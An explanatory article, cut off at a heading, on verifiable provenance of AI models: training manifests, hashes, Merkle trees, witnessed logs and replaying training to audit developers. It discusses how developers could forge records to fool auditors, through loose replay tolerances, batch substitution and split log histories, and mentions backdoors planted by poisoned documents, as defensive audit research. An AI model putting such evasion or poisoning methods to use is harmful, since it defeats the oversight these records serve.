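# Verifiable AI provenance: training-data manifests, model fingerprints and inference logs as evidence for outside auditors

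## What is recorded, and what an auditor wants to know

AI provenance is the documented origin and history of an AI model, or of something a model has produced. It covers the data, the code and the computation, and also the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that fix how the model responds. Provenance is verifiable when an outsider can check the documents without relying on the word of the company that wrote them. Two parties have a part in this. The developer trains the model or serves it to users, and keeps the records. The auditor, who may work for a regulator, a court, a customer or a specialist firm, checks them. (Cryptographers usually say prover and verifier.)

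At present, auditors mostly have to trust the developer. Most people reach a large model through an API, an interface that sends requests to the developer's servers and returns text, and the text does not show which model wrote it. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that a provider could serve a version that is cheaper to run than the one the customer paid for, and the customer might not notice the drop in quality.

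### Three records in the life of one model

To build a language model, a developer collects web pages, books and code, removes duplicates and junk, and splits the rest into tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. The training manifest records this stage. It lists the data and their sources, the processing steps and ideally the order in which training used the data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a wider record that also covers the training scripts, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate and random seeds, the type of chip, and the start and end times of the run. A signature then ties this record to the resulting model file, so that nobody can attach the claims to a different model.

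The developer's own data team writes the manifest, and the developer may later have a reason to change it. It might list books the company had no licence for, or the questions from a benchmark on which the model later scored well. An employee or intruder who added poisoned documents (texts crafted to give the model a hidden behaviour) also has a reason to tamper with the manifest, and in that case the developer is the victim.

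Training turns the data into a set of weight files, and a hash of those files (a short value computed from their contents) identifies that exact version. Evaluators then test the model, and their report should name the weight hash. If the developer later trains the model a little further, or stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory (quantization), the files and their hash change. A developer who doesn't want to repeat the evaluation has a motive to keep citing the old one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends also hashing the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around each user's message, because changing the formatting can alter the model's behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

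The operator of a deployed model can keep an inference log of inputs, outputs and settings. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies an entry with the time, hashes of the query and response, the hash of the model's weight manifest, the hardware device, the quantization level and the serving software version. It calls ordinary server logs self-certifying because the organisation that writes them also controls the system that could change them. After an accident, that organisation has a reason to remove an entry. A user suing the company may also have a reason to doctor a transcript, and a log that outsiders can trust would then protect the developer.

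### The tools

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A match therefore shows that two files are identical. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) observes that the hash of a saved model authenticates the file but reveals nothing about the process that produced it.

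A developer creates a digital signature by signing a statement with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature is genuine and that the statement has not changed since it was signed. The developer cannot later deny having signed the statement, but it can sign a second one that contradicts the first.

Timestamps need to come from an outside service, because a date that the developer writes in its own file is weak evidence. Usually, the service receives a hash of the data, adds the time and signs the two together. This shows that the data existed by that time, though they could be much older.

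A commitment is a published value that ties the developer to its data now and lets it reveal the data later, or only to an auditor. According to Balan and colleagues, a commitment must be binding, so that the developer cannot later reveal different data, and hiding, so that the published value discloses nothing. A hash of the data alone is binding but hides poorly when the content is easy to guess, since anyone with a copy of a suspected book can hash it and compare. The standard remedy is to hash the data together with a long random number, which the developer keeps secret until it reveals the data.

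Logs grow, and a hash chain deals with that. Each new entry goes through the hash function together with the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

where ‖ means joining end to end. If someone edits entry 500 in a log of 10,000, every hash from the 500th onward changes, and an auditor who kept only the last value will notice. *AuditWeave* (2026) uses a chain of this kind to record how an AI-assisted conclusion came about. The weak point is that a developer can rebuild a whole chain in moments if nobody outside holds an earlier value from it. Checking one old entry against the latest hash also means working through everything after it.

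A Merkle tree makes the check on a single item short. Take four files, F₁ to F₄. In the version that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify for public logs of website certificates, the developer computes:

- four leaf hashes, a = H(0 ‖ F₁), b = H(0 ‖ F₂), c = H(0 ‖ F₃) and d = H(0 ‖ F₄)
- two hashes above them, g = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b) and h = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)
- the root, H(1 ‖ g ‖ h), which it signs and publishes

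The 0 and 1 at the front prevent anyone from passing off an inner hash as a file. Suppose an auditor has F₃ and the published root and wants to check whether F₃ is in the tree. The developer sends d and g. The auditor computes c from the file, then h from c and d, then a root from g and h, and compares that root with the published one. If they match, F₃ is in the tree, because a false file could pass only if the developer had found two different inputs with the same hash. The proof is 64 bytes long and does not disclose the other three files.

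Each time the collection doubles, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one hash. For a collection of 2³⁰ documents, about 1.07 billion, a proof that one document is included takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A plain list of all the leaf hashes would take about 34 gigabytes.

An auditor can also use the tree to check that a log has only grown. Suppose the developer adds three files to the original four. In the layout that Laurie and colleagues define, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to a single value covering the three new files. An auditor who kept the old root needs only that value to confirm that the first four files are still there, unchanged and in the same order. A dishonest log operator can still show different trees to different auditors, and Laurie and colleagues say that their checks do not catch this.

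### Training steps, checkpoints and why a second run differs

An auditor can use hashes to detect later changes to the description of a training run. To check whether the description is accurate, the auditor might replay the run, which means repeating the recorded computation and comparing the results.

Training proceeds in steps. At each one the machine takes a batch of data and measures how badly the current weights predict it. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the error changes. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a paper from Germany's federal office for information security, writes the whole run as a chain:

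f₀ → f₁ → … → fₖ

Each f is the network at one point in training, and a single function T produces the next f from the current one and a batch of data. In theory, the starting weights, T and the sequence of batches determine the final model. An auditor doesn't have to start from f₀, because developers save checkpoints as they train. With two neighbouring checkpoints and the batches between them, the auditor can replay just that stretch.

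A checkpoint has to hold more than weights. Berghoff's also contains the number of steps taken and, where needed, the state of the random-number generator. Most modern optimizers also keep a running record of past gradients, called the optimizer state, and a replay without it goes wrong at once. For example, a simple optimizer might keep a value m for each weight. At each step, it sets m to 0.9 times its old value plus the new gradient, then lowers the weight by 0.1 times m. If m was 2 and the new gradient is 1, m becomes 2.8 and the weight falls by 0.28. An auditor who had the weights but not m, and started m at zero, would calculate a fall of 0.1 and might accuse an honest developer of fraud.

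A training run's position in its data matters just as much. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could replay any step. The run's saved state includes the number of documents used so far from each source and the partly filled window of text waiting for the next batch. The team published a hash for every step and a full checkpoint every hundred steps.

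Even with all of this in hand, two honest runs usually disagree. Computers hold most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed count of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, has a stark example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

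0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to 10²⁰, but the 0.1 survives if the two large numbers cancel first. Ordinary sums lose far less. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) added 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders and got answers that differed only in the last two bits.

GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, split a sum into many parts and add the parts in parallel. In training, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the order of addition typically varies because many processing units add to the same place in memory as they finish, mostly when computing gradients. When a finished model answers questions, the order varies for a different reason. Thinking Machines found that a server changes the order with the number of requests it is handling together, so the reply to one user depends on how busy the machine is. The company sent one prompt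 about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the relevant routines so that the number of requests no longer changed the order, all 1,000 replies were identical.

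Hardware makes a difference too. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs produce identical bits when the chip model, software, number format and division of work between chips stay the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains why results can differ between GPU generations, which may use different routines for the same multiplication and whose circuits round differently internally. Donaghy and colleagues therefore distinguish determinism, where the same machine produces identical results each time, from reproducibility, where different machines produce identical results. An auditor whose hardware differs from the developer's needs reproducibility.

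These differences matter because they can grow. In inference, one changed token changes the rest of the reply. Yuan and colleagues found that one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In training, every step starts from the result of the last. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites earlier work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild a small model released by the research institute Ai2. The researchers matched the starting weights exactly, as well as the data order, but not the GPU type or the exact software libraries. On the paper's measure of distance, their copy ended 1.15 from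 the released model, and a second run of their own ended 1.12 from their first.

An honest rebuild can therefore differ from the original about as much as it differs from another rebuild, so the simplest audit, retraining the model and comparing hashes, fails. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* also concludes that a mismatch proves nothing. Developers can remove much of the variation if they plan for it. DeepSeek built deterministic routines for its V4 models with little loss of speed, by its own account. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, though it reports that one common routine reduces throughput by up to 37.9%. Getting different kinds of hardware to agree takes more resources, and Donaghy and colleagues needed about five times as much as for an optimized ordinary run. Whether an auditor can replay a run exactly thus depends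 largely on choices the developer made before training began.

### Eight questions

Auditors come with different questions, and a record that settles one may be useless for another.

1. Is the deployed model the one that the evaluators tested? Equal weight hashes would settle this if the auditor could be sure which files the server had loaded. A developer can publish the right hash and run something else.

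2. Did the model produce this output? The question comes up whenever a user and a company disagree about a transcript. An auditor can feed the logged input to the logged model and compare, but *Inference for Reasoning Models* cautions that a good run record does not guarantee an identical replay, which may also require the history of batches and caches and the random states.

3. Was this document in the training data? A Merkle proof of 960 bytes shows that it was in the manifest. Someone still has to connect the manifest to the training run.

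4. Was that document absent? An author who refused a licence wants to know, and so does an evaluator who fears that the model has seen the test questions. This is much harder than showing presence. Some data structures do allow a short proof that a given hash is missing from them, but a reformatted or translated copy of the document has a different hash, and the developer may have trained on material that it never listed.

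5. Did the developer follow the declared procedure, and use the declared amount of compute? Any rule that applies above a threshold of computation depends on the answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the developer hand over a training transcript (the sequence of checkpoints, batches and settings said to have produced the model) to a data centre that both sides trust, which would rerun parts of it.

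6. Does this model descend from another? A company might adapt a rival's weights and present the result as its own. Weight hashes are no help here, because the lightest further training changes the files. The auditor has to look for a statistical fingerprint, a pattern in the outputs or weights that persists when the files differ.

7. What happened in an incident? *AuditWeave* puts the reviewer's request as seeing the evidence beneath one conclusion, in order, with assurance that nobody changed it. That evidence takes in the documents the model retrieved and the steps that processed them, and a log of prompts and replies alone would miss both.

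8. How will the model behave in new situations? For many auditors this is what the other seven are for, and provenance answers it only indirectly. Someone could know every document in the training set and still be unable to predict what the model will do with an unfamiliar request.

### Unaltered, true, complete

People often call a log "verified" after checking only one of three separate properties. A log is unaltered if it is the same today as when the developer committed to it. It is true if its entries describe what happened. It has coverage if everything that happened is in it.

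Hashes, signatures and timestamps deal with the first. A developer can still sign and timestamp a false manifest, and every later cryptographic check will succeed. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues write in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard of June 2026 for public registers of signed statements, that such a register does not prevent dishonest issuers but does hold them accountable. This is useful because a developer that has to commit early must settle on its lie before it knows what the auditor will ask, and must then keep every later statement consistent with it.

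To check that a record is true, an auditor must compare it with something outside it, such as a replay. Coverage can be incomplete even when every entry is true. Suppose a model handled 10,000 conversations in a day and the operator built its Merkle tree from 9,999 of them, leaving out the one that ended in an injury. The root would be valid, and an auditor could recompute all 9,999 entries without learning of the missing conversation. To discover the gap, the auditor needs other evidence, perhaps the injured user's own copy or an independent count of the traffic.

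Omissions are easier to detect in training records, because each step builds on the one before. If replaying the listed batches from one checkpoint reproduces the next exactly, unlisted data had no effect in between. Donaghy and colleagues argue that approximate checks could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a few documents can plant. Even an exact replay covers only the run that the developer chose to show. If the supposedly random starting weights came from an earlier, undeclared run, every later step would still pass the check.

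A record with all three properties may still accurately describe a bad model. Berghoff notes that his method guarantees that the listed data went into the training, but that someone must still check the data for poisoning.

### Six views on what the evidence should rest on

Researchers have not agreed on where an auditor's confidence should come from. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the summary of a May 2026 workshop that drew over 100 researchers and engineers, covers approaches ranging from cryptographic proofs to power sensors. Some would build on signed records in append-only logs, so that a developer who lies leaves lasting evidence of it. Others want the auditor, or a machine that both sides trust, to rerun samples of the recorded work. Cryptographers hope to replace the rerun with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct and discloses nothing else about the data.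 A fourth group would trust the hardware, using chips that sign a statement of the code and model they have loaded and shield both from the machine's operator. A fifth prefers to test the model's behaviour from outside for traces of its identity and training data, since such tests need little or no cooperation from the developer. Finally, some hold that no set of records can replace direct access to the model and the people who built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes a similar position, calling for deep, secure and timely access to information and resources.

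## Signed manifests and append-only logs

Software companies have dealt with a smaller version of this problem for years. A customer who installs a program usually can't see how the publisher built it, and an attacker who gets into the build process can ship malicious code to every customer at once. Security engineers responded with component inventories, signatures and public logs, and some of them now want AI developers to adopt the same tools. The developer would sign a statement about each dataset and model, have an outside party timestamp it, and place it in a log that nobody can edit without detection.

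The case for signed manifests and append-only logs rests on incentives more than on cryptography. A company risks little by making a claim on its web page, because it can change the page if the claim turns out to be false. A signed and logged claim stays on record under the signer's name, and the signer can't predict what evidence from a former employee or a lawsuit might later contradict it. Slides from Transparency.dev, a project that promotes such logs, call this "reputation staking". The developer also needs no special chips, discloses no data if it publishes only commitments, and doesn't have to wait for an auditor. An auditor who arrives three years later may still find the record usable. Other verification methods depend on these records too, since nobody can replay a training run that the developer never recorded.

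Audrey Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, compares AI models with reproducible software builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code in the same environment gets the same file, bit for bit, so a stranger can check a program by rebuilding it. Debian, a free operating system, has reached over 96% of its packages in one release. Frontier models have no comparable identity, Tang writes, and the "Model 4.5" of today and of tomorrow might be different models. Tang proposes three steps:

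1. The developer puts a hash in the name of every deployed version, and outsiders can replay that version's outputs under deterministic inference.
2. Secure hardware records the safety tests behind the developer's published report, with complete transcripts.
3. The developer deposits a copy of the deployed system with a third party, which releases it on a schedule fixed in advance.

The third step does the most for accountability, because a developer that lied about the hash or the transcripts would know roughly when the lie would come out. The comparison with software is also weaker because compiling a program takes an ordinary computer minutes or hours, while training a large model takes thousands of chips weeks or months. A hash therefore identifies the model without giving outsiders a practical way to rebuild it.

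### The fields of a useful record

A training manifest that lists only file names and hashes would give an auditor little to check. The table shows a fuller one, with invented entries.

| Field | Example entry | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Web crawl; a publisher's archive | Look for a named collection |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0; contract with a news agency | Ask the rights holder to confirm it |
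| Collection date | 3–9 March 2026 | Rule out texts that appeared later |
| Filters | English only; quality score above 0.7 | Run the filter on a sample and compare |
| Deduplication | Method and similarity threshold | Estimate how many near-copies remain |
| Mixture weights | 60% web, 30% code, 10% books | Work out how often training used a source |
| Order | Batch number of each document | Find the data behind a given training step |
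| Synthetic data | 8 billion tokens, with the generator's weight hash and prompts | Trace text back to the model that wrote it |

Developers often leave out the mixture weights, which can matter more than the size of a source. Suppose a run uses 1 trillion tokens and draws 10% of them from a book collection of 10 billion tokens. That is 100 billion tokens of books, so each book appears ten times on average, and this repetition makes the model more likely to memorise passages. The order of the data also matters for security. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order of the data or its split into training and test sets, without changing any document.

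SPDX's *Dataset* profile requires two licence entries for each dataset. The declared licence is the one that came with the data, and the concluded licence is the one the person compiling the record believes applies. A developer that signs both has committed itself to a judgement about which licence applies, and can't later say it merely copied the declared one.

The record of the finished model needs to include the weights, the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the quantization, any adapters and the system prompt (the operator's standing instruction to the model). An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour and works only with the base model it came from. C2PA lets developers record an adapter either as a fine-tuned model or as half of a pair with its base model, but it has not yet given guidance on how to represent the pair.

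### What a weight hash misses

An operator can change what users get by adding an adapter or changing the system prompt, without changing the base weights or their hash. Conversely, many people run a compressed copy of a model, and its hash has no visible connection to the one the developer signed.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how far outsiders can close that second gap. They write the compressed file as

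Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where W is the full-precision weights, θ the compression recipe, C the calibration data, M the tokenizer, template and metadata, and E the build environment, including the compiler and processor type. A signature on W fixes one input out of five. Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for running models on personal computers, and found 198 that they could assess. None recorded the build environment, for which the format has no field, so an outsider could not re-derive a single file from the published record alone.

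In four well-documented repositories, the published details reproduced none of the files in the most popular compressed format. After Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one common processor type, and five of eight on another. The first detail was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds. The second was the precision chosen for each group of weights in some models. Fixing the compiler setting made results match across the tested machines and raised the model's error at predicting text (its perplexity) by only 0.06%, so better disclosure would have little downside here.

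Signing only the compressed file would be simpler but would not rule out a backdoor. A third party usually does the compressing, and Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest one can validly sign a file with a backdoor. They want whoever compresses a model to sign the full list of inputs, so that others can repeat the compression. An individual draft at the IETF, which sets internet standards, would record hashes of the source weights, the compressed file and the compression tool. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it has no standing as a standard. Liu and Tsai object that a hash identifies the tool without describing it well enough for someone on a different machine to build an equivalent.

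Chat templates and wrapper code need the same protection as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through those files that signing only the weights does not stop. A signature on the whole bundle would stop it if the operator checked the signature each time the model ran.

### Five formats compared

C2PA, the coalition behind signed origin labels for photos and video, offers the simplest way to record a model's ancestry. Each model or dataset has a signed manifest, stored in a separate file, that lists its "ingredients" with a hash of each. A fine-tuned model's ingredients are the base model and the new data, while a checkpoint's are the previous checkpoint and the data used since. An auditor can use these manifests to trace related models back to a shared ancestor.

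SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for software bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of everything that went into a product. CycloneDX covers training in more detail. Its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) shows how to record data sources, selection criteria and preprocessing, and how to describe training as a series of tasks with inputs and outputs, down to the GPU model and software image. CycloneDX 1.7 is an international standard, Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). However, according to SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024), adoption was slow at the time and many existing AI inventories were incomplete or inaccurate.

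Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, argue that inventories of this kind list components without linking them cryptographically. Their design signs every dataset, piece of training code, configuration and weight file, and links each to whatever it came from. If someone swaps a dataset, the downstream hashes no longer match. Their comparison now understates the capabilities of CycloneDX, which supports signed annotations and can record both the declared and the observed training procedure. It also slightly overstates what TAIBOM provides, because a signed link from a dataset to a weight file is still the developer's statement that the dataset was used to produce the weights. Safronov and colleagues themselves caution that "trusted", as they use it, doesn't mean secure.

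OpenSSF Model Signing covers less than the other four. It hashes each file in a model's folder and signs the list, and it doesn't yet include training data, although OpenSSF plans to add data sources and the hardware used. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how it works with Sigstore, a free signing service:

1. The training system proves its identity with a login token and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
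2. It signs the file hashes, and the signature and certificate go into a public log.
3. The developer publishes the model with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the signature.

Anyone can check these later, even after the certificate has expired, and the company can watch the log for models that an insider has signed in its name. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. Checking has lagged behind signing, and in July 2026 *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found that operators who download models to serve them still had to verify the signatures by hand. Google (2025) adds that the guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, a condition that applies to every format here.

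An auditor would do best to combine a CycloneDX or SPDX inventory for the detail, TAIBOM-style links between the parts, and a logged signature over the whole. CycloneDX has announced a version 2.0 that would attach an author, a method and evidence to each claim, so that one file could hold both a developer's conclusion and an auditor's contrary one.

### How witnesses stop an operator from showing two histories

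Certificate Transparency is the model for most public logs of this kind. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and a careless or hacked one can issue a site's certificate to someone who doesn't own the site. Certificates therefore go into public logs, where domain owners can look for any they never requested. As Laurie and colleagues acknowledged, a dishonest log operator can show one version of the log to the domain owner and another to the victim. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) still lists this "split-world" attack among the system's flaws.

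Newer logs add witnesses, independent parties who countersign the state of the log. The operator signs a checkpoint, which contains the number of entries and the root of the tree, and sends it to each witness with a proof that it extends the last checkpoint that witness saw. The witness checks the proof, signs the new checkpoint and stores it. An auditor accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

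Suppose a developer runs its own log and enters a training manifest as item 5,001. Two years later a court asks for the manifest, and the developer wants to remove a book collection from it. The developer can build a new tree with the altered manifest in seconds, but the witnesses will refuse to sign it. They have already signed a checkpoint that covers the original item, and no valid proof can show that the altered tree extends that checkpoint.

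If there are M witnesses and auditors require N signatures, two contradictory checkpoints need 2N signatures between them, so at least 2N − M witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never does this, so the developer has to corrupt at least that many. With nine witnesses and a quorum of six, it has to corrupt three. With a quorum of four it needs none, because it can show one tree to four honest witnesses and a second tree to four others. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds such logs, describes the same danger when two parties trust entirely different witnesses.

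Sigstore's *Rekor v2* introduced a redesigned signature log with built-in witnessing. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 signing* notes that the log's entries no longer carry their own timestamps, so a developer who wants a dated record has to get the date elsewhere.

Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains that witnesses make sure everybody sees the same log but don't read its entries, so somebody else has to check whether the contents are legitimate. For web certificates, that job falls to the domain owner, who knows which certificates it asked for. A training manifest has no such reader, because few outsiders know what a developer trained on, and if the entry is a commitment, they can't see what the developer claims. I think the comparison with certificates is weakest here, since the log will preserve a false manifest without anyone noticing that it is false.

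### What logging costs

Speed is rarely an obstacle. *AuditWeave* takes about 22 microseconds to add an event to its hash chain, compared with 0.24 microseconds for a plain list, and checks a chain of 100,000 events in 1.2 seconds. Its test suite edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events in 2,000 trials, and verification detected the change every time. Any correct hash chain would detect these changes, so the result mainly shows that the code has no obvious bug. The trials did not cover the method's known weakness, which is that an operator can rebuild the entire chain.

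In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured the slowdown from waiting for each log entry to reach the disk, which such figures can leave out. A computer normally holds new data in memory before writing it to disk, and a crash in between destroys the log entry for an answer the user has already received. Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, records whether each AI request was allowed and gives the caller a signed receipt. With entries held in memory, the median delay was 142 microseconds and the system handled about 27,000 requests a second. When it waited for the disk each time, the delay rose to 16 milliseconds and the rate fell to about 240 requests a second. Extra worker threads didn't help, because entries have to go into the log one at a time.

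A 16-millisecond delay is short compared with the time a language model takes to write a reply, but a ceiling of 240 requests a second would constrain a large service. The receipt therefore records whether the entry had reached the disk. Grouping 100,000 entries into a signed Merkle tree took another 97 milliseconds. Beshane also reports that the released code for an earlier version did not reproduce its published performance claims, and removed that version's zero-knowledge component.

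*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves a property called non-equivocation, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different sequences of entries with the same final hash. Despite its name, this property doesn't prevent split histories, because an operator can still give two auditors different final hashes. Catching that operator still takes witnesses or auditors who compare the hashes they received.

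### False entries, near-copies and missing documents

A signature can be valid even when the signed statement is false. A sample record in CycloneDX's guide mistakenly pairs a model's score of 58.2 on a knowledge test with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The interval can't be right, since it doesn't contain the score, but a developer could sign the record and the signature would verify.

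Exact hashes have a different limit, since they miss even lightly edited copies. A developer can reduce the problem by hashing short overlapping passages instead of whole documents. An article of 1,000 words contains 988 passages of 13 words, and changing one word in the middle alters 13 of them, so 975 still match. But the list of hashes becomes far longer, and the hashes still miss paraphrases and translations.

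Proving that a document is absent is harder still. An ordinary Merkle tree can hold documents in any order, so a proof about one position can't rule out the document being at another. Sorting the leaves by hash solves this. Suppose the hashes, shortened to two digits, are 12, 35, 58 and 90, and an author's book has the hash 41. The developer proves that 35 is in second place and 58 is in third. Since 41 would have to fall between them, it is not in the tree. For a billion documents, the two proofs total about 2 kilobytes.

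The argument fails if the developer has put 41 at the end, out of order. So someone must check that the whole list is sorted, or the developer must use a tree in which a hash's digits determine its position, so that an empty position proves absence. *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), an IETF working-group draft about messaging users' encryption keys, adds an efficient way to search a log that Certificate Transparency lacks.

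Training data adds two complications. First, replaying a run requires the documents in the order they were used, so the developer needs a second tree and has to show that both trees contain the same items. Second, privacy is a harder problem. If the developer hides each document's hash with a different secret random number, the author can't calculate which hash to look for. Using one secret key for all documents would make the search possible again, but the auditor would need that key or a proof that the developer had applied it correctly. Even a perfect proof would cover only the manifest, which may not match the data used in training.

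### The reply from liability and whistleblowing

Defenders of signed records can accept all of this and answer that people find the lies, while the record makes their findings harder to explain away. Suppose an engineer leaks an internal list of training data. Without a commitment, the company can call it an early draft. The company can no longer use that excuse if the list and its secret random numbers reproduce a root that it published two years earlier.

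A leak helps less directly if the company committed to a false manifest from the start, because the true list won't match anything in the log. But the company can't withdraw the false manifest. Once a court orders it to open the commitment, auditors can show that the signed manifest is false by finding a single document that was demonstrably used in training but isn't listed. The company might claim that someone stole its signing key, but this is hard to believe if the entry was in a public log for two years without the company objecting.

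How much signed manifests and append-only logs deter lying depends on the odds of discovery. If a false manifest is worth $200 million to a developer and exposure would cost $1 billion, lying is financially worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. Signatures and logs raise the cost of exposure, and they raise the chance somewhat by giving whistleblowers firmer evidence. The chance may still be low where few employees know the truth and all of them have reason to keep quiet. To raise it, an auditor has to test the record against the computation itself.

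## Checking a training record by replaying parts of it

An auditor can check a training record without waiting for a leak by replaying some of the training. If the developer listed false data for a step, replaying that step with the listed data will usually produce a checkpoint different from the recorded one. Supporters of replay conclude that a training record is credible only if an auditor can recompute parts of it, and only if those parts are chosen at random after the developer can no longer change the record.

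Repeating the whole run would be more convincing, but it takes too much computing power. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much as all AI developers combined. The value of a partial replay depends on how many steps the auditor repeats and how closely the results must match. The first schemes failed mainly because they let the results differ too much.

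### Proof-of-Learning and its tolerance

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to help a company show that it had trained a model that someone else had stolen. A thief has the final weights but not the history behind them. In their scheme, the developer saves the weights every k steps and records the settings and the data in each batch. It then encrypts this record for the auditor, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. In a dispute, the auditor loads one of the saved checkpoints, repeats the next k steps and accepts the result if

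d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W′ is the auditor's result, W is the developer's next checkpoint, d is a measure of distance and δ is a tolerance for rounding differences.

To save work, the auditor repeats only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, because Jia and colleagues expected a forger's shortcuts to appear as unusually large jumps. The starting weights also need a check, because a thief could train the stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. They must either pass a statistical test for randomness or come with a proof of their own, so that a chain of proofs leads back to a random start.

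Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as honest training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) disputed this the same year in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, with forged records that passed the check using less computation. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included several of the scheme's inventors, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that these forgeries were fragile. One kind never worked for them, and another worked only if the forger chose the spacing of the checkpoints, which should be up to the auditor. One of the 2021 experiments used a tolerance loose enough to accept weights that were 10% off after 100 steps. Fang and colleagues then produced forgeries that succeeded across many settings with a fraction of the computation the earlier ones needed.

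The tolerance was the main weakness. Rounding noise varies with the hardware, the software and the stage of training, and nobody had a good model of it. A fixed tolerance δ has to be large enough for the noisiest genuine step, so it can let a forged step pass where there is less noise. The rule for choosing which steps to repeat also failed, because a forger who knows that the auditor checks only the largest changes can keep those genuine. Fang and colleagues reported that scaling the tolerance to the size of each update stopped every attack known at the time. They could not prove that it would stop new attacks, and concluded that a proof would require a better theory of how neural networks learn.

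### How much error honest hardware makes

A related worry is data forging, in which a developer alters a genuine training record to deny having used certain data. Several groups had argued that a developer could swap a batch containing an author's book for a different batch with nearly the same effect on the weights, and so "prove" that it never used the book. The auditor would attribute the small mismatch to rounding.

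Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured that mismatch in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They trained four small networks, with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, and recomputed each recorded step ten times to find the normal noise. At standard 32-bit precision, this noise stayed at or below about 10⁻⁶. When they replaced a whole batch using the published methods, the error was at least 10,000 times larger, which an informed auditor would notice at once.

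Suliman and colleagues' results are less reassuring for a single document. In bfloat16, a less precise number format common in language-model training, the honest noise is larger. When they replaced one example in a batch of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than that noise. A forger would still have to succeed every time the example came up, and the results varied widely during training. But large language models are often trained on a document only once, in a batch of a thousand or more examples, and both conditions make forgery easier.

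The experiments also show why a safe tolerance is hard to choose. For one of the networks, an auditor with an RTX 4090 graphics card would see errors of about 10⁻⁸ when repeating its own work, but an honest developer who had trained on a Tesla V100 could produce a mismatch of 10⁻⁶. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the auditor would wrongly reject this developer's record. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would avoid that, but would let a dishonest developer with an RTX 4090 introduce errors a hundred times larger than that card's noise.

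When Suliman and colleagues switched on the software's deterministic mode, the error on matching hardware fell to exactly zero. An auditor with the same chips and software can then drop the tolerance and treat any difference as a failure. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic as a general rule, since the original hardware is not always available. Most later designs have nevertheless required matching chips and software, because any tolerance lets small deviations add up over thousands of steps.

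### Tying the order of the data to the data

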